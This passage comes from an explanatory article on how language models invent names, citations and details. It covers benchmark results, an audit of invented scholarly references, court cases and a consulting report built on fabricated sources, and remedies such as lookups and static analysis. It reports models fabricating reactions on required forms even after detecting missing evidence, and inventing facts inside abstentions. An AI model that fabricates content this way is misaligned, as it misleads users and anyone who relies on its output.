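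BullshitBench, which the model-testing site Arena describes, comes closer. Its 100 questions combine real terms from software, finance, law, medicine and physics in ways that make no sense. Three models grade whether each answer clearly rejects the question, accepts it, or falls in between. In early 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 clearly rejected 91 percent of the questions. The open model Qwen 3.5 clearly rejected 78 percent, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro 48 percent each, and Google's later Gemini 3.1 Pro 37 percent. DeepSeek V3.2, which also did badly in the study by Dasu and colleagues, clearly rejected 13 percent.

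Larger models tended to do better, but DeepSeek V3.2 did no better than the smaller Qwen 3.5. Several model families did worse with extended reasoning switched on. Arena suggests that reasoning training rewards models for solving whatever problem they receive, so the extra effort may go into constructing an answer.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was one of three equally weighted graders, so favouring its own answers could have added at most 33 points to its result, which is less than its lead over GPT-5.4. A bigger limitation is that someone who knows the subject can recognise a nonsensical question from its wording, but nobody can tell from a well-formed package name whether the package exists. A model that scores high on BullshitBench may therefore still fail to question `dotenv-vault-lite`.

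### Sixty thousand things that do not exist

*PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) provides better evidence on closed models because the 23 models tested included four of Google's Gemini models. Jung and Gonen built a set of 62,411 nonexistent concepts by recombining parts of real ones, much as language models compose package names.

To make technical terms, they joined pieces of words and put the results into existing phrases. For example, they combined "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule", then replaced "nuclear" in "nuclear chemistry" to get "entermolecule chemistry". For events, places and creative works, they combined a common pattern with a more specific phrase, such as "Battle for" with "Wagner". They then searched for each result in Dolma, a collection of 3.4 billion documents, and discarded any that appeared even once. This removed 31,001 of the 109,573 candidates,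 and they thinned out the rest so that no pattern dominated.

A missing match does not prove that something doesn't exist, so the researchers had a model with web search look up 2,260 of the concepts. It flagged 4.6 percent as real. Leaving these out changed the hallucination rates by about a third of a percentage point on average.

The questions asked whether the concept existed, what it meant, when it originated and where. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the answers, and any answer that treated the concept as real counted as a hallucination. These are some of the rates for technical terms:

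| Model | Whether it exists | What it means | When | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3% | 26.4% | 0.9% | 3.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% | 69.3% | 85.3% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4.1% | 54.8% | 55.0% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.3% | 33.2% | 12.5% | 16.4% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3% | 41.6% | 14.1% | 27.1% |

When asked whether a term exists, Gemini 2.5 Flash was wrong 3.3 percent of the time, yet it explained nonexistent terms ten times as often when asked what they meant. It must therefore have been able to recognize many of the nonexistent terms it explained. Either yes or no can follow "Does it exist?", but "What does it mean?" presupposes a meaning, so a definition is the more likely continuation. The newer Gemini 3.6 Flash did worse than 2.5 Flash on all four kinds of question about terms, but better on all four kinds about events and other named things.

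Larger models did not reliably make fewer errors. When Jung and Gonen asked where a nonexistent event or other named thing was, the error rate of the Qwen 3 models fell from 33 to 16 percent between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters, then rose to 43 percent at 32 billion. Llama's rate rose from 4 percent with 8 billion parameters to 36 percent with 70 billion, but the smaller Llama model also abstained fairly often on common concepts that do exist, so its low rate is less impressive than it looks.

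More reasoning appeared to help GPT-OSS 20B, but the comparison is unreliable. At the medium reasoning setting, the model finished only 24.5 percent of its answers about where a term came from before it ran out of tokens. The published rates leave out the unfinished answers, which may have been about the harder terms. MiniMax-M3 also had trouble finishing its answers in the study by Dasu and colleagues.

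Jung and Gonen also asked about real concepts, some common (at least 500 matches in Dolma) and some rare (at most 15). Across eight models, abstention rates on nonexistent concepts correlated strongly with those on rare concepts (0.78) but only weakly with those on common ones (0.31). Some models are more cautious overall, but that would produce a correlation for common concepts too. The models also worded their abstentions similarly for nonexistent and rare concepts.

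The models would behave this way if they were responding to a concept's familiarity, as the known-name features that Ferrando and colleagues found inside Gemma 2 do. Training a model to reject planted names could therefore make it reject obscure real things too.

Models were somewhat more likely to give a false description of a concept when its name looked more natural, meaning that it was easier to predict. The correlation between a concept's probability under a language model and its hallucination rate was only 0.19, but it was positive in all seven open models examined.

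An abstention can also contain invented details. When asked where the nonexistent "Delta Air train crash" happened, Gemma 3 12B gave a town in New York State. Mistral 7B's answer began with a caveat that this was not a widely known incident, then described a collision involving a Delta shuttle train at Los Angeles airport, with an exact date. Qwen 3 8B's answer also expressed doubt about the event but added a false story about a plane and a derailment in Atlanta. Jung and Gonen checked 64 abstentions by hand and found false information in 17 percent of them.

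### Forms that require an answer

Programs often ask models for structured data instead of prose, commonly in JSON, a text format in which each value has a labelled field. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) kept the input and the question the same and changed only the format of the answer.

In the main test, 13 models had to describe people's reactions to a social media post. They were told that it had 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but were not given the text of any reply. The test used 40 such posts on different subjects. One answer format was a few sentences of prose. Another was a JSON form in which any field could be left empty or marked "insufficient evidence". The strictest format required a sentiment from a fixed list, a minimum number of themes and a representative quotation. Usman counted any concrete claim about the reactions as a fabrication.

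| Model | Prose | Form that allows "insufficient evidence" | Form with required answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 fabricated a reaction in one of 40 prose answers and on all 40 required forms. Claude Haiku 4.5 fabricated none on the required form because it refused to fill it in, explaining in prose that it could not do so honestly. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 39 of 53 times. All nine open models fabricated reactions on every required form.

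Claude Sonnet 4.6, which did best on BullshitBench, described the unseen replies in 98 percent of its prose answers. Its ability to reject nonsensical questions evidently did not carry over to sensible questions with missing evidence.

A second test used support tickets that gave details such as priority and the number of earlier contacts, but stated that nobody had transcribed the customer's call. When GPT-5.5 answered in prose, it fabricated nothing about these tickets. When it had to fill in a form, it chose a mood such as "frustrated" from a fixed list in all 20 cases. But in the form's free-text field for a quotation, it never made one up and wrote that no quote was available.

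So GPT-5.5 detected the missing call and still filled in the mood on the same form. Neither a lack of knowledge nor a failure to detect the gap can explain that. The model could abstain in the free-text field, but the fixed list for the mood offered only moods. The `payments.py` example has a similar constraint once the model has started to write a code name.

Some software enforces a form by blocking every token that the format does not allow. The remaining probabilities then have to add up to one:

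P′(token) = P(token) / sum of P over all allowed tokens

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.96 to the start of an abstention, 0.02 to "mixed" and 0.01 each to "positive" and "negative". If the form allows only the three moods, the probability of "mixed" rises to 0.50 and the others rise to 0.25 each. The software would then record a mood to which the model had originally given a probability of 0.02 or less.

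GPT-5.5 was under no such restriction in Usman's test. The form was part of the prompt, so the model could have refused it in prose, as Haiku did. Usman's explanation is that models are trained to follow a format as a strict requirement and to abstain only as a weaker preference. This fits the results, but Usman did not train any models to test it. In a smaller test with ten trials per model, a written instruction not to infer sentiment made no difference to GPT-5.5 on the required form, but it stopped the open model phi-4 from fabricating anything.

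Usman also ran five open models with enforced formats. In about 200 trials, the models never left the sentiment, themes or quotation empty or answered "insufficient evidence" for them, even when the format allowed it. They used "insufficient evidence" 12 times for a less important field, the level of controversy. Usman concludes that these models avoid the option when using it would mean giving no answer. But the same models had fabricated reactions in 82 to 100 percent of their prose answers, so there is little sign that they had detected the missing replies. The evidence that a model can detect a gap and still fill it comes mainly from GPT-5.5.

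These results need some caution because *PhantomFill* has a single author and its items are synthetic, in English, and limited to two kinds of document. A language model judged the prose answers and a program scored the forms, but that difference is unlikely to explain a jump from 2 to 100 percent. The strict definition of fabrication is also debatable. When a high-priority ticket comes from a customer who has already made contact three times, "frustrated" is a guess with some basis, unlike an invented quotation.

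Usman accessed the closed models through the companies' coding tools, which may add hidden instructions. Usman argues that these would only weaken the effect, but an instruction to follow output formats exactly could strengthen it. In OpenAI's tests with missing charts, strict output rules made GPT-5.2 much more likely to answer, which offers some independent support for this possibility. The same rules made almost no difference to GPT-5.1, so the influence of such rules depends on the model.

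Adding an "insufficient evidence" option takes little effort, and it cut GPT-5.5's fabrication rate from 100 percent to zero. It made little difference to Opus 4.8, whose rate was already low, and did not help most of the open models. Refusing in prose may also crash a program that expects JSON. On the support tickets, Opus 4.8 avoided this by returning valid JSON of its own design, with the status "insufficient_data" and a reason. A program would still have to recognise that reply, but it could distinguish it from a report of the customer's mood.

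## In 2025 and 2026: invented references in circulation, and the checks that catch them

Experiments measure how often models invent names, but not how many of those names are published, since people can check an answer before they use it. Published inventions are easiest to count in scholarly citations, because researchers publish millions of citations and large public indexes list most of the works they could refer to.

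### An audit of 111 million references

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from 2020 onwards. The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which host work that has not yet been peer reviewed, and from a 10 percent sample of PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles.

A program extracted each reference's title and searched for it in two indexes of scholarly work, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. This matched 95.1 percent of the references. GPT-4o-mini then removed entries that were unlikely to be academic works and repaired badly extracted titles, which left 1.54 percent unmatched. In the last step, a search of Google Scholar, a reference passed if it had a clear match there or if several papers had cited a work with the same title.

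Some real works fail all of these searches, so the researchers did not label any single reference as invented. The share of references with no match was fairly stable until late 2022 and rose sharply from 2023. The researchers treated the increase above the earlier level as the share of references that were invented.

| Collection | Papers checked | Invented share of references, August 2025 | Invented references that month |
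|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 1,465,145 | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 261,928 | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 421,698 | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 374,807 | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The data end in August, but if the trend continued to December, the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. PubMed Central accounts for almost two thirds of the August total, apparently because the researchers extrapolated from its sample to the whole archive. The average arXiv paper in the audit has about 30 references, so a share of 0.39 percent is roughly one invented reference for every eight or nine papers.

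Zhao and colleagues call the estimate conservative, mainly because they looked only for titles that don't exist. Their check misses real titles with the wrong authors and invented titles that several papers have already cited. But it can flag a real paper cited under a garbled title. A feature in Nature (2026) describes a researcher named Cabanac who found a citation resembling one of his own preprints. It gave *Nature* as the journal, although he had never formally published the work, and the DOI did not lead to the preprint. The citation could count as an invented paper or as a mangled reference to a real one, depending on the definition.

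These shares are far smaller than the 19.9 to 91.4 percent that experiments between 2023 and 2025 found among citations written by models. Authors may be catching most of the inventions, or they may take few of their citations from models, and the audit cannot distinguish between these explanations. If models supplied 2 percent of all references and invented 20 percent of those, 0.4 percent of all references would be invented even if nobody checked them.

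### Who cites invented papers, and who gets the credit

The invented references are spread thinly across many papers. On arXiv, the share of papers with no match for up to a tenth of their references rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with no match for at least half rose by 0.1 points. On SSRN, the share with no match for at least half rose more, by 2 points.

Invented references were most common in the social sciences and computer science. Across arXiv's subfields, their share correlated with the estimated use of language models in writing (0.44), and the relationship also held for individual papers. The steepest rise began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Zhao and colleagues suggest that tools that search the web and assemble citations automatically came into use at that time.

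Small teams and newcomers had the highest rates of unmatched references. On arXiv, last authors on papers with unmatched references had published 62 percent fewer papers before 2023 than last authors on comparable papers. By 2025 they had caught up in yearly output. The researchers connect this to language models, which make it easier to write papers quickly, though people early in their careers would partly catch up anyway.

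The names attached to invented papers were 22 percent less likely than those in real references to match anyone with a publication record. The names that did match belonged to more prominent researchers, with 69 percent more publications and 58 percent more citations than those named in comparable real references. Next-token prediction would produce this pattern, because a prominent name appears often in text about its field. GPT-4, for example, attributed an invented textbook to Hillier and Lieberman. There is also weaker evidence that invented references favour men's names, by 6.4 percentage points.

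Few of these references are caught before publication. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected, and by August 2025 the share of invented references was 4.5 times as high in these as in accepted manuscripts. The moderators do not check reference lists systematically, so they were probably reacting to other faults. An estimated 78.8 percent of the invented references still passed moderation. Of the invented references in 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that later appeared in journals, 85.3 percent remained in the published version. Journals in the top tenth by impact had the lowest rate and those in the bottom tenth the highest, with no clear trend in between.

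### Courts and a consulting firm

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about material invented by AI. It listed 149 cases in June 2025 and 690 in mid-December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). By October 10, 2026, it listed 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States (Vaquill, 2026). The database grew by about three cases a day in the second half of 2025 and five a day after that. More than 800 of the cases involve licensed lawyers, according to Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, and most of the others involve people representing themselves.

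Charlotin generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material, so filings that nobody questioned are missing. Part of the growth may come from judges and opposing lawyers checking more often. eDiscovery Today doubts this, because better detection should also have turned up more cases from 2023 and 2024. But courts seldom reopen old filings to check their citations, so those cases would probably stay hidden.

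A senior prosecutor in England recently cited a nonexistent precedent to the High Court. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes *The Guardian*'s understanding that the precedent came from an AI answer generated during an internet search.

The consulting firm KPMG published a report in October 2025 on how companies use AI agents to serve customers. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* found that only five of the report's 45 citations were accurate. Another 28 pointed to a real source but had a reworded title or other false details, and 12 were too vague to trace. GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI text, judged that 14 of the 33 traceable sources did not support the claims they were cited for. For example, the report cited a Japanese railway's 2019 press release as evidence that the railway used AI agents, but the release does not mention AI. In another source,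 the "agents" were human employees. KPMG removed the report from its websites and began an investigation, according to The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report*.

### The feature that ChatGPT invented first

A feature that a language model invents can later become real. Soundslice is a website that turns photographs of sheet music into notation that people can play and edit. Its founder noticed that users were uploading screenshots of ChatGPT conversations containing guitar tablature typed in plain text, which the site could not read. In *Adding a feature because ChatGPT incorrectly thinks it exists*, Holovaty (2025) explains that ChatGPT had been telling people to create a Soundslice account and import such tablature to hear it played. The company decided to build an importer for it.

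ChatGPT's advice was false until Soundslice built the importer and true afterwards, without any change in the model. This amounts to an accidental swap test, in which Soundslice changed and the answer could stay the same. The original advice was ungrounded because ChatGPT would have given it whatever Soundslice could do. The invented feature led to the real one, as with Lanyado's `arangodb`. A later model that has read about the importer, or looks it up, can base the same advice on the real feature.

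A Google Scholar search can return an entry for a paper that doesn't exist, because the site includes works found only in other papers' reference lists. Zhao and colleagues found that entries with no real publication behind them have multiplied since 2024.

### What each remedy compares

A remedy has to connect the name to something other than the model's own prediction. Which inventions it catches depends on what that something is. Completely nonexistent names are the easy case, and three others are harder:

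- **A real package with an unrelated purpose**, such as the `langchain` package in Ruby's registry.
- **A real source that does not support the claim**, such as the railway's press release.
- **A made-up label on working code.** Suppose a model writes a correct retry loop and adds a comment that it follows the "Merrow backoff standard", which does not exist. The program runs perfectly.

| Remedy | Nonexistent name | Real package, unrelated purpose | Real source, unsupported claim | Made-up label on working code |
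|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplying documents or search results | Often prevents it | Helps if the documents state the purpose | Helps if the model reads correctly | Little effect |
| Looking the name up | Catches it | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it only if someone looks up the label |
| Static analysis of code | Catches some | Catches it if the code calls functions the package lacks | Does not apply | Misses it |
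| Matching quotations | Catches false quotations | Does not apply | Misses paraphrases | Does not apply |
| Allowing only existing names | Prevents it where the list applies | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it in comments |
| Training abstention | Reduces it | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect |

### Supplying documents or search results

The most direct remedy for the missing `payments.py` is to send the file again. When the user doesn't have the right document, software has to find one, and the answer depends on both finding the right document and reading it correctly.

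In a 2025 article cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Varun Magesh and colleagues found that legal research tools that retrieve real cases before answering still hallucinated 17 to 33 percent of the time. That rate covers all false and unsupported answers, so far fewer may have named nonexistent cases. Zheng and colleagues found that neither retrieval nor asking a model to revise its answer did much to reduce invented Rust crates. However, their parser had probably counted some correct code as inventions, and no change to the prompt could have removed those false positives.

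Search also changes the kind of error. The KPMG citations look as if a tool found real web pages and described them badly, and GPTZero suspects that the authors used an AI referencing tool. A bad description of a real page is better than an invented page because a reader can eventually find the source and see what is wrong, but it takes longer to detect.

### Looking the name up

A lookup can check citations after the model has answered, without relying on the model. For US law, the nonprofit Free Law Project offers a free service that compares citations with more than 18 million in its database and flags the ones it can't find. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) built CiteVerifier, an open-source program that checks academic citations on a large scale.

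The reader still has to compare the result with the citation. The page reference for the invented *Varghese* case, for example, leads to a real decision with a different name. Hicks points out that a lookup also does not show whether a case supports the argument or whether a later court has overturned it. She cites research in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside.

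A failed lookup doesn't prove that a reference or package name is invented. In the audit of scientific papers, 1.54 percent of references were still unmatched before the Google Scholar search, several times the invented share on arXiv, bioRxiv or PubMed Central. A journal that treated every failed search at that stage as an invention would mostly accuse honest authors. A lookup can also miss a real Rust package, because it can have one name on crates.io and another in programs. Zheng and colleagues therefore searched the packages' code repositories for alternative names. They also had to add the crates that come with the language and its compiler. A successful lookup doesn't guarantee that a package is safe, since an attacker may have registered the name.

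Where no good index exists, comparing several models' answers can serve as a rough substitute. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) checked 69,557 citations from ten commercial models. Accuracy rose from 16.5 to 95.6 percent when the researchers kept only citations that at least three models had given. Separately trained models can agree on a well-known paper because each has stored it, but they usually invent different fakes. However, the filter discards real papers that only one model cites, and it would not catch the 104 invented npm and PyPI package names that all five models Churilov tested produced.

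The same study found that a simple classifier could often recognise invented citations from their text alone, with an AUC of 0.834 on models it had not seen in training. The main sign was a short author list, averaging 1.81 names. Zhao and colleagues also found that invented references credit smaller teams. In the classifier study, none of the ten models gave a formal citation in 3,030 responses to prompts that did not ask for one. The study treats this as evidence that asking for citations causes the inventions, but the request alone does not explain why a model supplies a false one.

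### Checking code without running it

Static analysis tools examine a program without running it. They compare every call in the program with descriptions of each library's functions and the kinds of value those functions accept. This lets them detect an invented function inside a real package, which a registry lookup cannot do.

Miranda-Pena and colleagues tested two standard Python tools, Mypy and Pyright, and a set of grammar rules that they generated from library documentation. They applied these to programs by six models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 and Qwen3 8B, on three benchmarks that require libraries. Depending on the model and benchmark, static analysis detected 14 to 85 percent of the library hallucinations. Some of these detections were accidental, because a tool can flag a faulty program for an unrelated reason. To find out how many were, the researchers read 200 failures from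 each benchmark:

| Benchmark | Flagged by Mypy or Pyright | Flagged for the right reason | Detectable in principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| DS-1000 | 56.7% | 37.6% | 77.0% |
| Odex | 19.0% | 4.0% | 70.5% |
| BigCodeBench | 23.0% | 10.0% | 48.5% |

The last column is the researchers' estimate of what a better tool of this kind could detect. Some of the gap is fixable. Python lets the type of a value change while a program runs, and the tools often fail to track it. For example, averaging one column of a data table gives a different kind of object from averaging two. Other failures can't be detected this way because the request was ambiguous or the answer depends on data the tool never reads.

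Incomplete library descriptions make a check reject real names and miss invented ones. The grammar flagged `tf.int32`, a real data type in TensorFlow, because the documentation it used did not list it. It missed the invented parameter `punctuation_pattern` because the program had imported `CountVectorizer` directly, so the call did not mention the library's name. Pyright also often raised false alarms. On DS-1000, only 61 percent of the Claude 3 programs it flagged contained an error of any kind. But it found 70 percent of Claude 3's faulty programs, while the reasoning model o3-mini found 43 percent when asked to judge whether the code would run.

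Finding a fault is easier than fixing it. When o3-mini repaired Claude 3's DS-1000 programs using Pyright's report, the share that ran rose from 73.1 to 80.3 percent, but the share with correct results rose only from 42.7 to 44.3 percent. Without the report, o3-mini got slightly more programs to run than with it, and just as many correct. A program can run once every name in it is real, but still not do what the user asked. Most of the models in this study are old, so the proportions would be different today, but Python's dynamic typing would cause the same trouble.

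### Matching quotations

Software can search a source for the exact words an answer quotes. A long match is good evidence that the words came from the source, through copying or recall, because a model is very unlikely to compose the same fifteen words by chance. The same search works for names in code. If `retry_with_backoff` does not occur in `payments.py`, the answer is wrong, but if it does, as in Ana's file, the model may still have guessed it.

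The method applies only to quotations. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a fee dispute in Delaware in which one side's lawyers admitted using generative AI on a brief without verifying the citations. Their corrected version removed the false quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. An exact-match program would have flagged the first version and passed the second. Even a genuine quotation can mislead, for example if the court was summarising an argument that it went on to reject, so someone has to read the surrounding passage.

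### Allowing only existing names

Software can enforce a list of approved names the same way it enforces a format, by blocking every token that would lead to a different name. If the list came from the functions in `payments.py`, the model could not write `retry_with_backoff()`. If `charge_again()` were the only function in the file, the model would have to write that. With thirty functions, it would pick the most probable one, which could be a real function that does something else.

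Miranda-Pena and colleagues tried this by applying their grammar while three small open models wrote code. Across the three benchmarks, the rate of library hallucinations fell in six of nine comparisons and rose in three. The share of correct programs fell in six of the nine. The hallucination rate could rise because the grammar did not cover every way of calling a library, and because the researchers counted some errors unrelated to nonexistent names. With the grammar, the average response took about 35 seconds instead of 22.

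A model can satisfy the list and still fail. In one example, a program needed to draw a horizontal stem plot, a chart of points on thin lines. Without the restriction, the model used the outdated Matplotlib parameter `use_line_collection`. With it, the model used three valid parameters that style the lines and markers, but none that made the plot horizontal. The restriction moved probability to other names but added no information about which one the task needed.

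### Training models to abstain

Abstention training makes a model more likely to leave a name out, but it does not check whether the name refers to something real. It suits missing files and unanswerable questions, where there is nothing to look up. Scoring rules that penalise wrong answers can support it, as can forms that accept "insufficient evidence". It does little when a model treats familiarity with a name as knowledge, and it cannot show users that the remaining answers are right.

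Abstaining more often also reduces the number of correct answers, and developers do not always make newer models more cautious. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions answered from memory. The newer model gives more correct answers but also more incorrect ones, and its net score is slightly lower.

### Error rates of current models

Developers mostly publish rates of false claims, which include wrong dates and wrong descriptions as well as invented references. OpenAI measured these rates for its GPT-5 generation in ordinary ChatGPT traffic with web browsing switched on. GPT-5 in reasoning mode got 4.5 percent of its claims wrong, compared with 12.7 percent for o3, and 4.8 percent of its responses contained at least one major false claim, compared with 22 percent of o3's. On three public tests of long factual answers, also with browsing,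 OpenAI reported rates between 0.6 and 5.7 percent for five reasoning models, including o3. The tests were therefore much easier than users' own questions, at least for o3.

GPT-5's error rate on SimpleQA without search is much higher, at about 44 percent, but it is not comparable because those questions are much harder than typical requests. Measuring the benefit of search would require testing the same model on the same questions with search on and off.

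For autumn 2026, *GPT-6 Astra Review* gives a hallucination rate of 4.2 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, down from 12.2 percent. This drop is hard to interpret. Fortune (2026) quotes a disclaimer from OpenAI's announcement that its scores are the best at any effort setting, so they may not match what a user gets at the default setting. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told the magazine that the model's system card does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations.

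Churilov's study is still the closest direct measurement of invented references in recent models, with a rate of 3.6 to 5.0 percent for package names. A registry lookup can flag almost all of the invented names before anyone installs them, but most of the other false claims in OpenAI's figures can't be checked against a comparable index.
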